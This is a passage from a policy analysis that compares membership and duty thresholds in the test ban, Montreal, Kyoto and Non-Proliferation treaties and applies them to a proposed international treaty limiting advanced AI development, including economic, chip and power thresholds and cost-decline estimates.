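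The list is also out of date. The United Arab Emirates and Belarus both started up their first nuclear power reactors in 2020, and neither is on it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is on it because it had a research reactor in 1995. These mistakes do little harm, since all three states have ratified the treaty. But the list is hard to correct, because Article VII allows parties to propose amendments only after the treaty has entered into force. Until every listed state ratifies, the states that have ratified could change the list only by negotiating a separate agreement.

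### The Montreal Protocol gave poorer states more time

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 obliges its parties to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It could enter into force once eleven states had ratified it, provided they accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals in 1986. A few large consumers could meet the consumption threshold. The Protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after it opened for signature.

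Under the original wording of the Montreal Protocol, published in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could meet every deadline ten years late. It could qualify when it joined or at any later time in the Protocol's first ten years. In return, it had to keep its consumption below that level.

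The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time to cut their use of CFCs so that they would join early, before they had built an industry around the chemicals. These countries had done little to damage the ozone layer, while Americans were using more than a kilogram of CFCs each per year. But hundreds of millions of people in China and India were expecting to buy refrigerators, and if their governments had stayed out, growth there could have cancelled the cuts made elsewhere.

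A per-person limit is fair, but damage to the ozone layer depends on total tonnage. China had about 1.1 billion people, so 0.3 kilograms each came to some 330,000 tonnes a year, slightly more than the United States consumed in 1986. The ten-year limit on the delay was therefore essential, because it meant that every party would eventually have to stop, however little it consumed at first.

The parties have since changed the schedule several times. For CFCs, they tied the ten-year delay to deadlines agreed in London in 1990, which gave developing countries until 2010. Richer countries then brought their own deadline forward to 1996, so the gap grew to fourteen years. The amended text, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat also publishes, sets separate dates for HCFCs, the replacement chemicals. Developing countries had to freeze consumption in 2013 and cut it by 67.5 per cent by 2025, and they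 must end it in 2030 except for a small allowance, mostly for servicing old equipment.

Negotiators split the single category of developing countries in two for HFCs, another family of replacements, which warm the climate but do not deplete ozone. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported during the 2016 talks that China would lead one group while other large users formed a second. Under the resulting amendment, most developing countries freeze consumption in 2024 and cut it to 20 per cent of their baseline by 2045. The other group freezes consumption in 2028 and cuts it to 15 per cent by 2047. This group includes India and Pakistan, but also wealthy Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. They argued that they are very hot and depend on air conditioning.

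### How well did Montreal work, and how did its categories age?

The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, according to the Turkish Directorate of Climate Change's *The 37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). The ozone layer is recovering, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) says the Protocol shows that governments can cooperate effectively.

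Compliance has been good but not perfect. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although every country was supposed to have stopped making it by 2010. They later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. At the November 2025 meeting, the committee that reviews compliance recommended suspending a party's right to trade in HCFCs, which no party had faced before (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Developing countries' later deadlines have not simply become permanent exemptions, because the other parties have shown some willingness to enforce them.

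The category of developing country has worked less well, because a state that qualifies keeps its status whatever happens to its economy. Since 1 January 1999, a developing country has been able to qualify by its consumption only when it joins, and hardly any states are left to join. Chile, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Uruguay all still had developing-country status after the main donor governments stopped counting them as developing countries for aid purposes. Brunei and Bahrain also had it in 2014, according to an American regulation reproduced by FindLaw.

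Some states have moved to developed-country status, but until 2023 they had done so only at their own request. That year, the United States proposed reclassifying China as a developed country. The US Senate had already voted 96–0 for a declaration that China was not a developing country (*US seeks to end China's developing country status*, in the trade magazine Cooling Post). Some delegates saw a slippery slope in letting one party nominate another, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023). China's delegate called the proposal an attempt to politicise the Protocol and asked for it to be removed from the agenda (*Daily report for 23 October 2023*). The parties did not reclassify China at that meeting.

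China had a point about politics, since the American proposal left out Singapore and Saudi Arabia. The United States also had a point, because few states will declare themselves no longer poor if the decision is theirs and being poor brings later deadlines and access to funding.

Even so, the Protocol's outdated category did far less harm than the test ban's outdated list has done. A misclassified state phases out a chemical some years late, but this doesn't stop other states from phasing it out on time. The parties could also write a schedule for each new family of chemicals without first settling which states were still developing countries.

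### Kyoto's list of industrialised states

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions only for industrialised states. The limits covered 2008 to 2012 and averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. The Protocol took its list of states largely from Annex I of the 1992 climate convention, which names the countries that belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) at the time, along with Russia and other states of the former Soviet bloc. There was a decent argument for limiting only these countries, since they had produced most of the extra carbon dioxide in the air, they were richer, and governments had agreed in 1995 that the talks would create no new commitments for developing countries.

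Kyoto also used the list to decide when the treaty would take effect. Article 25 required at least 55 ratifications, including enough Annex I states to account for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. This rule was much less fragile than the test ban's, because only states that together held more than 45 per cent of those emissions could block the treaty. No single state held that much, and the United States had 36.1 per cent.

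But absences add up. The United States refused to ratify in 2001, and Australia, with 2.1 per cent, followed. This left at most

100 − 36.1 − 2.1 = 61.8 per cent

of emissions, just 6.8 points above the threshold. Any state with a larger share than that could now stop the treaty. There were three: Russia with 17.4 per cent, Japan with 8.5 and Germany with 7.4. Japan and Germany ratified in 2002. Russia waited until November 2004, by which time it had secured the European Union's support for its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the Protocol entered into force in February 2005. A weighted condition does not abolish vetoes, but it does make them depend on who has already dropped out.

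Russia's weight under Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol was also out of date, because the article counted only 1990 emissions. Russian industry had collapsed since then, and by 2004 the country's emissions were about a third lower. Russia therefore had more bargaining power than its 2004 emissions would have given it.

### What emissions data show about Kyoto's list

The list of states with duties went out of date even faster. The table shows approximate shares of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement.

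| | 1990 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All Annex I states | 66% | 32% |
| United States | 23% | 13% |
| China | 11% | 32% |
| India | 3% | 8% |

In 1990, the listed states produced two-thirds of these emissions. By 2023 they produced a third, about as much as China, which had no limit under Kyoto. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter around 2006, the year after the Protocol entered into force. All 36 states that took full part in the first round of limits complied, some by buying credits from others, but world emissions still rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012.

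Negotiators could have foreseen some of this. South Korea joined the OECD in 1996, a year before Kyoto, but the list of countries with emissions limits was based on the OECD's 1992 membership, so South Korea had no limit. In July 1997, the American Senate had voted 95–0 against signing any agreement that limited industrialised countries' emissions without new commitments from developing countries. The list therefore helped to keep the United States, the largest emitter on it, out of the treaty.

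The parties to the Kyoto Protocol could not easily change which states had emission limits. Adding a state to the list, or changing its limit, required that state's written consent. Belarus asked for a limit and the parties agreed in 2006, but too few of them ratified the amendment for it to take effect. A second round of limits ran from 2013 to 2020, but the amendment that created it entered into force only on the round's last day, 31 December 2020. Those limits did not apply to the United States, Canada, Japan or Russia, and covered less than 15 per cent of world emissions.

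The list was only partly to blame for this. If Kyoto had required cuts from China and India in 1997, they would very probably have refused to join, and limits on a third of emissions may be better than limits on none. The main mistake was to include no way for states to move onto the list as they grew richer. The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped assigned limits and has each state choose its own. This required less of states, which made it easier to get them to join. The agreement also changed the entry condition to 55 per cent of global emissions, so that China and India counted, and it entered into force within a year.

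### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty draws its line at a date

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, divides its parties into two groups. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, which must forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for promises from the nuclear-weapon states.

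The date fell a few months before the United States and the Soviet Union presented their drafts of the treaty in August 1967. By then five states had tested nuclear weapons, the last of them China, in 1964. The treaty was meant to stop more states from building bombs, and a date in the past meant that no state could change its category by building one. A definition that said only "a state with nuclear weapons" would have allowed that.

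Any state can join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. To enter into force, it needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other signatories, which it had by March 1970. The other two nuclear powers, France and China, did not join until 1992. If the negotiators had required all five to ratify, as later negotiators did for the test ban treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty might have entered into force 22 years later.

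Almost every state is now a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their soil, joined on the same terms. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, but only five meet the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state.

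India shows the drawback of the fixed date most clearly. It exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, seven years too late, so it can join only by disarming, which it will not do. All five recognised nuclear powers would have to approve a change to the date, as would every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That makes a change almost impossible, and perhaps it should be, because if the parties moved the date for India, the next government considering a bomb would have reason to hope that they would move it again.

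### Lighter inspections for states with little nuclear material

The same treaty is more flexible about safeguards, the records, reports and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept them, but applying the full system to a country with no reactor and a few grams of uranium would achieve little. Since the 1970s, such a country has been able to sign a "small quantities protocol" with the agency, which suspends most of the procedures. About a hundred states have one.

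To keep the lighter treatment, a state must hold less than about one kilogram of plutonium or highly enriched uranium and less than ten tonnes of natural uranium, with further limits for other materials. If its holdings pass a limit, the procedures resume without a new treaty, a vote or an argument about whether the state is still developing. The agency estimates that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so the procedures resume well before a state has enough for one.

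A threshold based on a state's holdings is of limited use if nobody can check them, and the original version of the protocol gave the agency little means of doing so. It suspended routine inspections and the duty to send the agency a first report on the state's nuclear material. In 2005 the agency's board restored both, and refused the protocol to any state that had a nuclear facility or was planning one. But each state with an old protocol had to agree to the change, and some took a long time. Saudi Arabia, which was building its first research reactor, did not formally ask to give up its old protocol until 2024.

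### Starting a treaty is different from sharing out its duties

The table sets the rules side by side.

| Treaty | Criterion | What it triggers | Does it update? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | 44 named states with reactors in the mid-1990s | Entry into force | No | 35 have ratified; not in force after 30 years |
| Montreal | Developing country using under 0.3 kg per person | Later deadlines | States leave the category only by choice; parties revise the deadlines | 198 parties; ozone layer recovering; some rich states still in the category |
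| Kyoto | 55 parties, with 55% of Annex I emissions in 1990 | Entry into force | No | In force after seven years, without the United States |
| Kyoto | Named industrialised states | Emission limits | Only with the state's consent | Annex I share of world emissions fell by half |
| Non-Proliferation | Nuclear explosion before 1967 | Nuclear-weapon status | No, by design | Five recognised nuclear powers, four outside the treaty |
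| Non-Proliferation | Amount of nuclear material | Lighter inspections | Yes, as holdings change | Roughly 100 states; old version hard to check |

An entry condition that is too demanding leaves nobody bound, including the states that were eager to begin, whereas a treaty with a badly drawn rule on duties still operates, and its members can try to fix the rule if some states do too little. Montreal and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both started with a modest group of states and distinguished between them mainly through their duties, while the test ban did so only through its entry condition. Four treaties are a small sample, and Montreal had other advantages, especially that companies soon found affordable substitutes for CFCs. But the test ban's supporters cannot hold an inspection, as a direct result of the entry condition in Article XIV.

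A treaty with a modest entry condition can begin without the states that matter most, as the Kyoto Protocol did. Negotiators worried about this could make early members' duties conditional on others joining or, as Ramaker suggested, set an entry condition that expires. Either would put pressure on the missing states without giving any of them a permanent veto.

The cases also show that fixed lists become outdated, and that how outdated they become depends on how quickly the world changes. In thirty years, only a few states have come to qualify for the test ban's reactor list without being on it. The share of world emissions covered by Kyoto's list fell by half in about the same time, because China's economy grew so fast. A list of states able to build advanced AI would probably become outdated much faster, since on the earlier estimate the number of states that could pay for a capability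 that costs a billion dollars today grows sevenfold in three years.

A fixed line makes sense for a privilege that other states should not be able to earn by doing what the treaty forbids. The cutoff date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unfair to India and does not reflect which states now have nuclear weapons, but it means that no state can expect better treatment under the treaty for building a bomb. For assigning duties, the small quantities protocol is the best model among the four treaties, because it goes by what a state has now. This works only if inspectors can check what the state has.

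## Can a measure of economic development decide who must join?

Because advanced AI is expensive to build, a treaty could require membership only of states whose economies exceed a set size, and of other states once their economies grow past it. This rule might stay current, whereas a list of capable states goes out of date.

There is a good case for an output threshold. Statistical offices publish national output every year, so no inspections would be needed to find out which states are above it. The rule also names no country, which might have helped in the test-ban negotiations, where India, China and Israel objected to wording that singled out eight states. Fewer states would have to negotiate and ratify the treaty. If each state has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, as assumed earlier, the chance that all of them ratify is 36 per cent for the roughly 20 economies above $1 trillion,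 and practically zero for the 193 members of the United Nations. A state with no AI industry would not have to send diplomats, pass laws or host inspectors because of a technology it cannot build.

### What the published proposals do instead

Nobody appears to have proposed using a measure of economic development to decide who must join an AI treaty. The closest proposal is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), whose lead researchers came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge. It recommends dividing responsibilities among countries according to their development, technological capacity and "governance foundation". Its precedents are the climate convention and the World Trade Organization's easier terms for developing countries.

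But this affects only how much each country has to do. Every country would still take part, because a regulatory gap in any one of them could put the whole world at risk. The World Internet Conference calls this the "barrel effect", after the barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows.

*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) cites the Kyoto Protocol as a major example of international law that takes a state's level of development into account. Kyoto is the closest precedent for a full exemption, but its list of states with emission limits became outdated.

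The published draft treaties set thresholds for AI activity. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Any state could join, and the treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. Most of the other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulating between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues reject all exemptions, writing that a halt "must extend to all countries" to be effective.

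AI policy researchers have run into the same problem with economic categories. Earlier writers used the term "AI middle power" for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) dropped that test because it left out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in the paper's sample. It chose countries by their position in the AI economy instead.

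### Five places that would test the line

The table gives the International Monetary Fund's approximate figures for 2025, except for North Korea, which publishes no national accounts. South Korea's central bank puts the North's economy at about $30 billion, and the United Nations puts it at about half that.

| | Yearly output | Output per person | Why it matters to a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $4.1 trillion | $2,800 | Could easily pay for a large training run |
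| Netherlands | $1.3 trillion | $73,000 | Only source of EUV lithography machines |
| Taiwan | $880 billion | $38,000 | Makes almost all advanced AI processors |
| United Arab Emirates | $570 billion | $51,000 | Has trained large models and is building very large data centres |
| North Korea | $15–30 billion | $600–1,200 | Built nuclear weapons despite poverty and sanctions |

A threshold of $1 trillion in economic output, at which a billion-dollar project costs 0.1 per cent of output, would include India and the Netherlands but exclude Taiwan, the UAE and North Korea. Lowering it to $500 billion would add Taiwan and the UAE. Including North Korea would require a threshold so low that well over a hundred states would be above it, and negotiators would lose the advantage of a small negotiation.

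Under the 0.1 per cent rule, North Korea could spend at most $30 million on AI, and at the standard rate a capability that costs $1 billion today would fall to that price in about 29 months. If its leaders spent 2 per cent of output, far less than they are thought to spend on the armed forces, they could afford it in about four months. They also have money that doesn't appear in national output. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a single exchange in February 2025. Getting the chips would be harder for North Korea than finding the money.

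Output per person is an even worse measure. In the World Bank's July 2025 classification, the high-income threshold was just under $14,000 per person. China fell a few hundred dollars short of it, while Andorra, San Marino and the Bahamas were above it. A treaty that used this threshold to decide who must join would have left out China, one of the two countries whose membership matters most.

A training run costs the same whatever the country's population, so whether a government or company can afford one depends on the total it can raise. India's income per person is about a twentieth of the UAE's, but its economy is seven times as large. Income per person is a better guide to how much of a burden the spending would be.

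### What else could negotiators measure?

An economic line could use something closer to AI than national output. The table compares five possible measures.

| Measure | Does it predict capability? | Can outsiders measure it? | Can a state stay under it on purpose? | How fast can it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | Roughly | Usually | Seldom worth trying | Slowly, apart from revisions |
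| Output per person | Poorly | Usually | Seldom worth trying | Slowly, apart from revisions |
| Installed AI chips | Best of the five | Large sites, yes; smuggled chips, no | Yes, by hiding chips or renting abroad | In months |
| Data-centre power | For the largest sites | Fairly well | Yes, by using several small sites | In months or a few years |
| Chipmaking or research talent | Partly | Factories, yes; people, less so | Factories, no; people, yes | Factories, in years; people, in weeks |

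No government would shrink its economy to avoid a treaty, but economic statistics can change a lot without any change in what a country can build. Nigeria's measured output rose by 89 per cent in 2014, when its statisticians updated their methods. Ireland's grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there on paper. A state near the treaty's threshold could cross it in either direction for reasons unrelated to AI.

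Installed chips are a much better measure, because a developer can't do a large training run without them. The UAE stands out by this measure. In November 2025 the American government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to the Abu Dhabi company G42. The full 35,000 would have the computing power of at least 80,000 H100s, enough to do a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months.

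A state can acquire chips faster than it can ratify a treaty. In 2024 xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months, while the Council of Europe's AI convention had collected one ratification two years after it opened for signature. If a state must join only once its chips pass some limit, it could finish several large training runs before its parliament voted. This is a serious problem for any plan to add states "as they develop", whatever the measure. Such a plan works for a slow process such as industrialisation, but a country can acquire a large data centre within a year or two.

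Electricity is easier to observe than chips, since a big site needs power lines, substations and cooling that satellites can photograph. But ordinary computing also uses electricity. Data centres use about a fifth of Ireland's supply, mostly for work other than training frontier models. At the efficiency of Amazon's New Carlisle site, 10,000 H100-equivalents need only about 16 megawatts, which a large factory might use, and could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in a month. Even North Korea could spare that much, about half a per cent of its average generation. A limit in megawatts would also get looser each year as chips did more work with the same electricity.

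A measure based on chipmaking would include Taiwan and the Netherlands because they are suppliers, whereas the other measures either miss them or include them for the wrong reason. A state also cannot hide a chip factory or move it quickly. However, this measure would miss the UAE, which buys its advanced chips instead of making them.

Talent is hard to count. Publications show where researchers worked a year or two ago. A count by nationality would credit India with the many Indian engineers who work for American companies, while a count by residence could change as soon as a few dozen people took jobs elsewhere.

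Taiwan's disputed status also complicates any rule based on official figures. The United Nations doesn't publish separate national accounts for Taiwan, so a treaty that relied on them would have no figure for it. Negotiators would have to cover Taiwan through a special arrangement like the one Scher and colleagues suggest.

### A data centre in a state below the line

Even a perfect estimate of what each state could afford would miss what foreign companies could build there. Call this the haven problem.

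Bhutan shows how it might arise. Its economy is only about $3 billion, so 0.1 per cent of its output is $3 million. At the standard rate, it would be about four years before Bhutan could afford a capability that costs $1 billion today. But Bhutan has plenty of hydroelectricity, and in 2023 Bitdeer, a company based in Singapore, opened a 100-megawatt bitcoin mine there with the country's state investment fund.

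Bitcoin machines cannot train AI models, but suppose a company put AI chips on a site with the same power supply. At New Carlisle's efficiency, 100 megawatts would run about 64,000 H100-equivalents. These would cost around $2 billion at 2025 prices, two-thirds of Bhutan's yearly output. They could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six weeks.

Bhutan might stay below an economic threshold even while the data centre was being built and used. Buying the chips would count as investment, which adds to national output, but their cost would also be subtracted as an import, leaving output unchanged. The data centre would then add to output as it earned money in Bhutan, but a company that used it only to train its own models could record very little income there.

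Under a treaty that exempted Bhutan, the company's home state might be able to stop the training run if it were a party and its laws covered what its companies did abroad. A treaty should therefore require parties to pass such laws. But the company could come from a non-party or move its headquarters to one, and it would have good reason to move if it expected to make billions from the model.

The chip suppliers could refuse to sell to any non-party, as Scher and colleagues propose. This would probably work better, but Bhutan, though exempt from the treaty's duties, would be unable to buy AI chips, just like a state that had refused to join. Its government could reasonably complain that the country was under an embargo for being poor. If the suppliers made an exception for exempt states, those states could again serve as havens.

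Renting chips located in a member state is less of a problem than having a large number of chips in a non-party, which has no obligation to allow inspections. A customer in a non-party could rent the chips over the internet, but inspectors could monitor them in the member state. The draft treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows for this, and for members to ban such rentals if necessary.

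Shipping has had a similar problem for decades. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, although foreign companies own nearly all of it. Other countries protect themselves partly by inspecting foreign ships when they enter port. Such inspections would not work for AI chips, because a chip never needs to enter a member state again once it has reached its data centre.

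The simplest solution is for Bhutan to join before any company arrives. Until one does, a ban on large training runs would have almost no effect on the country, and inspections could begin with the first large shipment of chips.

### When experts predicted the bomb from industry and wealth

Governments have tried before to predict which countries would acquire a dangerous technology by looking at what those countries could make and afford. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, published a study that used measures of technical and industrial capability to judge which countries could build an atomic bomb. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a history of such forecasts, describes the study's three groups of countries. The last column of the table shows which countries went on to build weapons.

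| Judgement in 1960 | Countries | Built nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Could build a few bombs within five years | Belgium, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, France, India, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany | China, France, India |
| Had the money but lacked technical staff | Australia, Austria, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Netherlands, Poland, Yugoslavia | None |
| Had the technical capacity but lacked the money | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Norway, South Africa, Spain | South Africa |
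| In none of the three groups | | Israel, North Korea, Pakistan |

*The Role of Smaller Powers* (Doty, 1960) lists the same twenty countries as the first two rows, based on a study that a group of scientists undertook in 1958.

Of the 26 countries in the study's three groups, four built nuclear weapons. Seven countries have joined the nuclear powers since the start of 1960, and the other three were not in any of the groups. The top group had twelve members. Only one of its ten industrialised countries, France, built the bomb, while its other two members, China and India, both did.

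Falling costs also misled forecasters. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have the bomb within ten years. He said many more might follow, because the cost of making one would fall "by a factor of 2 to 5". The eight were China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Ten years later, only two of them, China and Israel, had nuclear weapons.

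McNamara had also rated how much these countries wanted the bomb, and China and Israel had the highest ratings of the eight. So motive was a better predictor than cost over those ten years. But McNamara rated India's motivation as low or unclear, and India tested a device in 1974.

Kennedy made the forecast famous at a news conference a month later. According to Realtime1960s's summary, he said that without an agreement to end nuclear tests, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975 there were six, or seven counting India, which had tested a device but may not have had a usable weapon.

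Kennedy was predicting what would happen without an agreement, and within five months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a partial test ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Some of the countries that never built a bomb might have built one without these treaties, so it would be unfair to call his prediction simply a bad one.

But treaties cannot explain all of it, since some countries had already held back. The British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox estimated in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957. They listed Canada, Sweden, India and Israel as countries that could build weapons and had chosen not to. India and Israel later changed their minds, which is a good reason to include capable states in a treaty even if they seem uninterested.

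Yusuf concludes that early forecasters put too much weight on technology and too little on intent. Many capable countries relied on American or Soviet protection, so they had less need for their own weapons. Foreign help also mattered. American intelligence estimated in 1957 that China would need major foreign assistance to acquire even one weapon within ten years. China received Soviet aid for a few years and tested a bomb in 1964. The bomb used enriched uranium, though American analysts had expected plutonium. A measure based on one way of building something can easily miss states that use another, just as the cost of a full training run misses states that download or distil a model.

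Pelopidas (2011) makes the broader criticism that American experts shared a view of nuclear history, the "proliferation paradigm", which limited the policies they could imagine. This criticism is relevant to counting the states able to pay for AI, because the earlier count of about 140 states by 2029 is based only on what states can afford, and most of them may never try to build advanced AI.

Still, advanced AI will probably spread more widely than the nuclear record suggests. Unlike a bomb, an advanced model can earn a great deal of revenue, so a company may build one in a country whose government has no interest in weapons. The cost of AI is also falling much faster. At the standard rate, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of more than four every year, which is close to the top of the range that worried McNamara.

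So industrial strength was a fair guide to which countries could build the bomb without help, but a poor guide to which of them would. An economic threshold for treaty membership would leave out states like Pakistan and North Korea, which is a more serious error than including too many states. Needlessly including Belgium takes up some diplomats' time, but leaving out a poor state whose government badly wants the technology could defeat the treaty.

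### Exempt poor states from the costs, not from the ban

Exempting harmless states from the ban itself saves them very little, although the proposal's strongest promise was that they would pay nothing. A state with no large data centres obeys a ban on large training runs by doing nothing. Its costs come from writing laws, filing reports, hosting inspectors and helping to fund the organisation that runs the treaty. Bangladesh worried about these costs when it considered the test ban. A treaty can reduce them for poor states without letting anyone train a dangerous model there.

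A measure of economic development is easiest to use for setting fees. The United Nations divides its regular budget mainly by national income, with a discount for countries where income per person is low. No member pays more than 22 per cent or less than 0.001 per cent. If an AI inspectorate cost as much as the test-ban organisation, about $139 million a year, a state on the lowest rate would pay about $1,400. Scher and colleagues would go further and charge only the members of their proposed Executive Council, at first the United States and China, but the inspectors would then depend on two governments for funding.

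Errors in a fee scale are fairly harmless. If statisticians overstate Nigeria's income, Nigeria pays somewhat too much until the next revision, but the error doesn't give anyone the right to build advanced AI.

A state's level of development can also decide how long it has to pass its laws and set up an office to deal with inspectors, since a small, poor government has fewer lawyers and engineers. But "developing country" is too broad a category for this, because it includes both India and Tuvalu, which don't need the same extension. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) describes large differences in AI capacity among developing countries, with Pacific island and Caribbean states as examples of one type.

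Inspections should depend on a state's holdings of advanced chips, not on its income. India's low output per person is a good reason to charge it less, but not to inspect a large Indian data centre less often. The obvious model is the small quantities protocol for nuclear material, under which a state has light duties until its holdings pass a limit. Miotti's draft provides a starting point by requiring each party to report the size and location of its large concentrations of advanced chips, so a party with none would have very little to report.

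A few governments could draft a universal ban and bring it into force among themselves, as Miotti's two-ratification clause allows, and the rest of the 193 could join later on lighter terms. This keeps most of the speed advantage of an economic threshold, but it gives poorer states less say in the rules, which is already a common complaint. The World Internet Conference cites a count in which only seven UN members had taken part in all seven of the main recent AI governance initiatives, and 118 had taken part in none.

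## How should the line move as costs fall?

If a treaty required every state with an economy above $1 trillion to join, negotiators would soon have to lower that threshold, because smaller economies could pay for a dangerous capability as it got cheaper.

### How fast would an income threshold have to fall?

If a capability costs C today and a state can spend a share s of its yearly output on one project, the smallest economy that can pay is T0 = C / s. With C at $1 billion and s at 0.1 per cent, T0 is $1 trillion. If the cost then falls by a factor of r each year, the threshold after t years should be

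T(t) = T0 / r^t

It reaches the smallest economy that matters, Tmin, after

t = ln(T0 / Tmin) / ln r

years. Let Tmin be $1 billion, a little less than the output of Samoa. Only about ten members of the United Nations have smaller economies. T0 is then 1,000 times Tmin, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91. At the standard rate, r is 4.23 and its logarithm is 1.44, so the threshold reaches $1 billion in 4.8 years. If algorithms stopped improving and only hardware got cheaper, at 1.41 times a year, it would take 20 years. *From AGI to ASI* puts hardware progress at about 1.5 times a year over six decades, which would make it 17.

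| Algorithmic gain per year | r, with hardware at 1.41 | Years until the threshold reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.41 | 20 |
| 1.5 times | 2.12 | 9.2 |
| 2 times | 2.82 | 6.7 |
| 3 times | 4.23 | 4.8 |
| 10 times | 14.1 | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 84.6 | 1.6 |

The range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2 to 6 times a year, gives between 6.7 and 3.2 years.

The rate at which costs fall matters more than the starting point. If the capability costs $10 billion today instead of $1 billion, the threshold falls to a given level only 1.6 years later at the standard rate. If states can spend 0.6 per cent of output, it reaches that level 1.2 years sooner. Economic growth of 3 per cent a year brings the date forward by about a month.

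Costs that do not fall could matter a great deal more. If a project always needs F dollars for engineers and other fixed expenses, the threshold becomes

T(t) = (F + (C − F) / r^t) / s

and never drops below F / s. With $10 million of fixed costs it stops at $10 billion, and about 150 economies are larger than that. With $100 million it stops at $100 billion, and only about 70 are. This is the best reason to doubt that every state will be able to build advanced AI within five years. But the fixed costs would shrink if AI took over more of the engineering, and Barnett notes that the leading companies are racing to automate AI research.

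Secrecy could also slow the fall in costs for smaller developers, but *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that they still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops completely. The formula leads to the same conclusion, since any r above 1 gives a finite date, though possibly a distant one.

The finding that algorithms help large training runs more than small ones offers states little protection. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would still take about 5 × 10^23 when the threshold reached $1 billion. Gundlach and colleagues found large gains at 10^22 FLOP, so a run of 5 × 10^23 would still benefit from better algorithms.

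The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability is falling, but frontier training runs keep getting more expensive, so a treaty concerned only with states that can keep up with the leaders would need a rising threshold. For a treaty against misuse or loss of control, the case for near-universal membership gets stronger every year, and slower algorithmic progress is the main thing that could weaken it. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, whereas governments could still repair a failure of chip monitoring.

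### The case for restricting research

Algorithms account for most of the difference between five years and 20, which is why Scher and colleagues want their treaty to restrict research as well as training. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they support it here partly because algorithms improve steadily and sometimes jump ahead, as with the transformer. They also worry that methods unlike today's neural networks might need far less computation, so a limit on training compute would hardly restrain them. People learn from much less data than current models do, so more efficient methods probably exist.

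Article VIII of the draft treaty covers research on new ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run across distant sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The treaty's technical body would class each kind of research as controlled, meaning that officials monitor it, or prohibited. Governments could not fund prohibited research or let anyone in their territory carry it out, teach it or publish it. If the restrictions stopped algorithmic progress but chips kept improving, the income threshold would still reach $1 billion in 20 years, so a halt lasting decades needs the chip restrictions too.

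To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and auditors would work inside high-risk organisations. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

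One objection is the harm to science. The draft permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. But it is hard to know in advance which research will do that. The inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on translation, and in 2017 an official could easily have classed their work as a harmless application. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will do little damage outside AI but accept that they may have to be "somewhat broad" within it.

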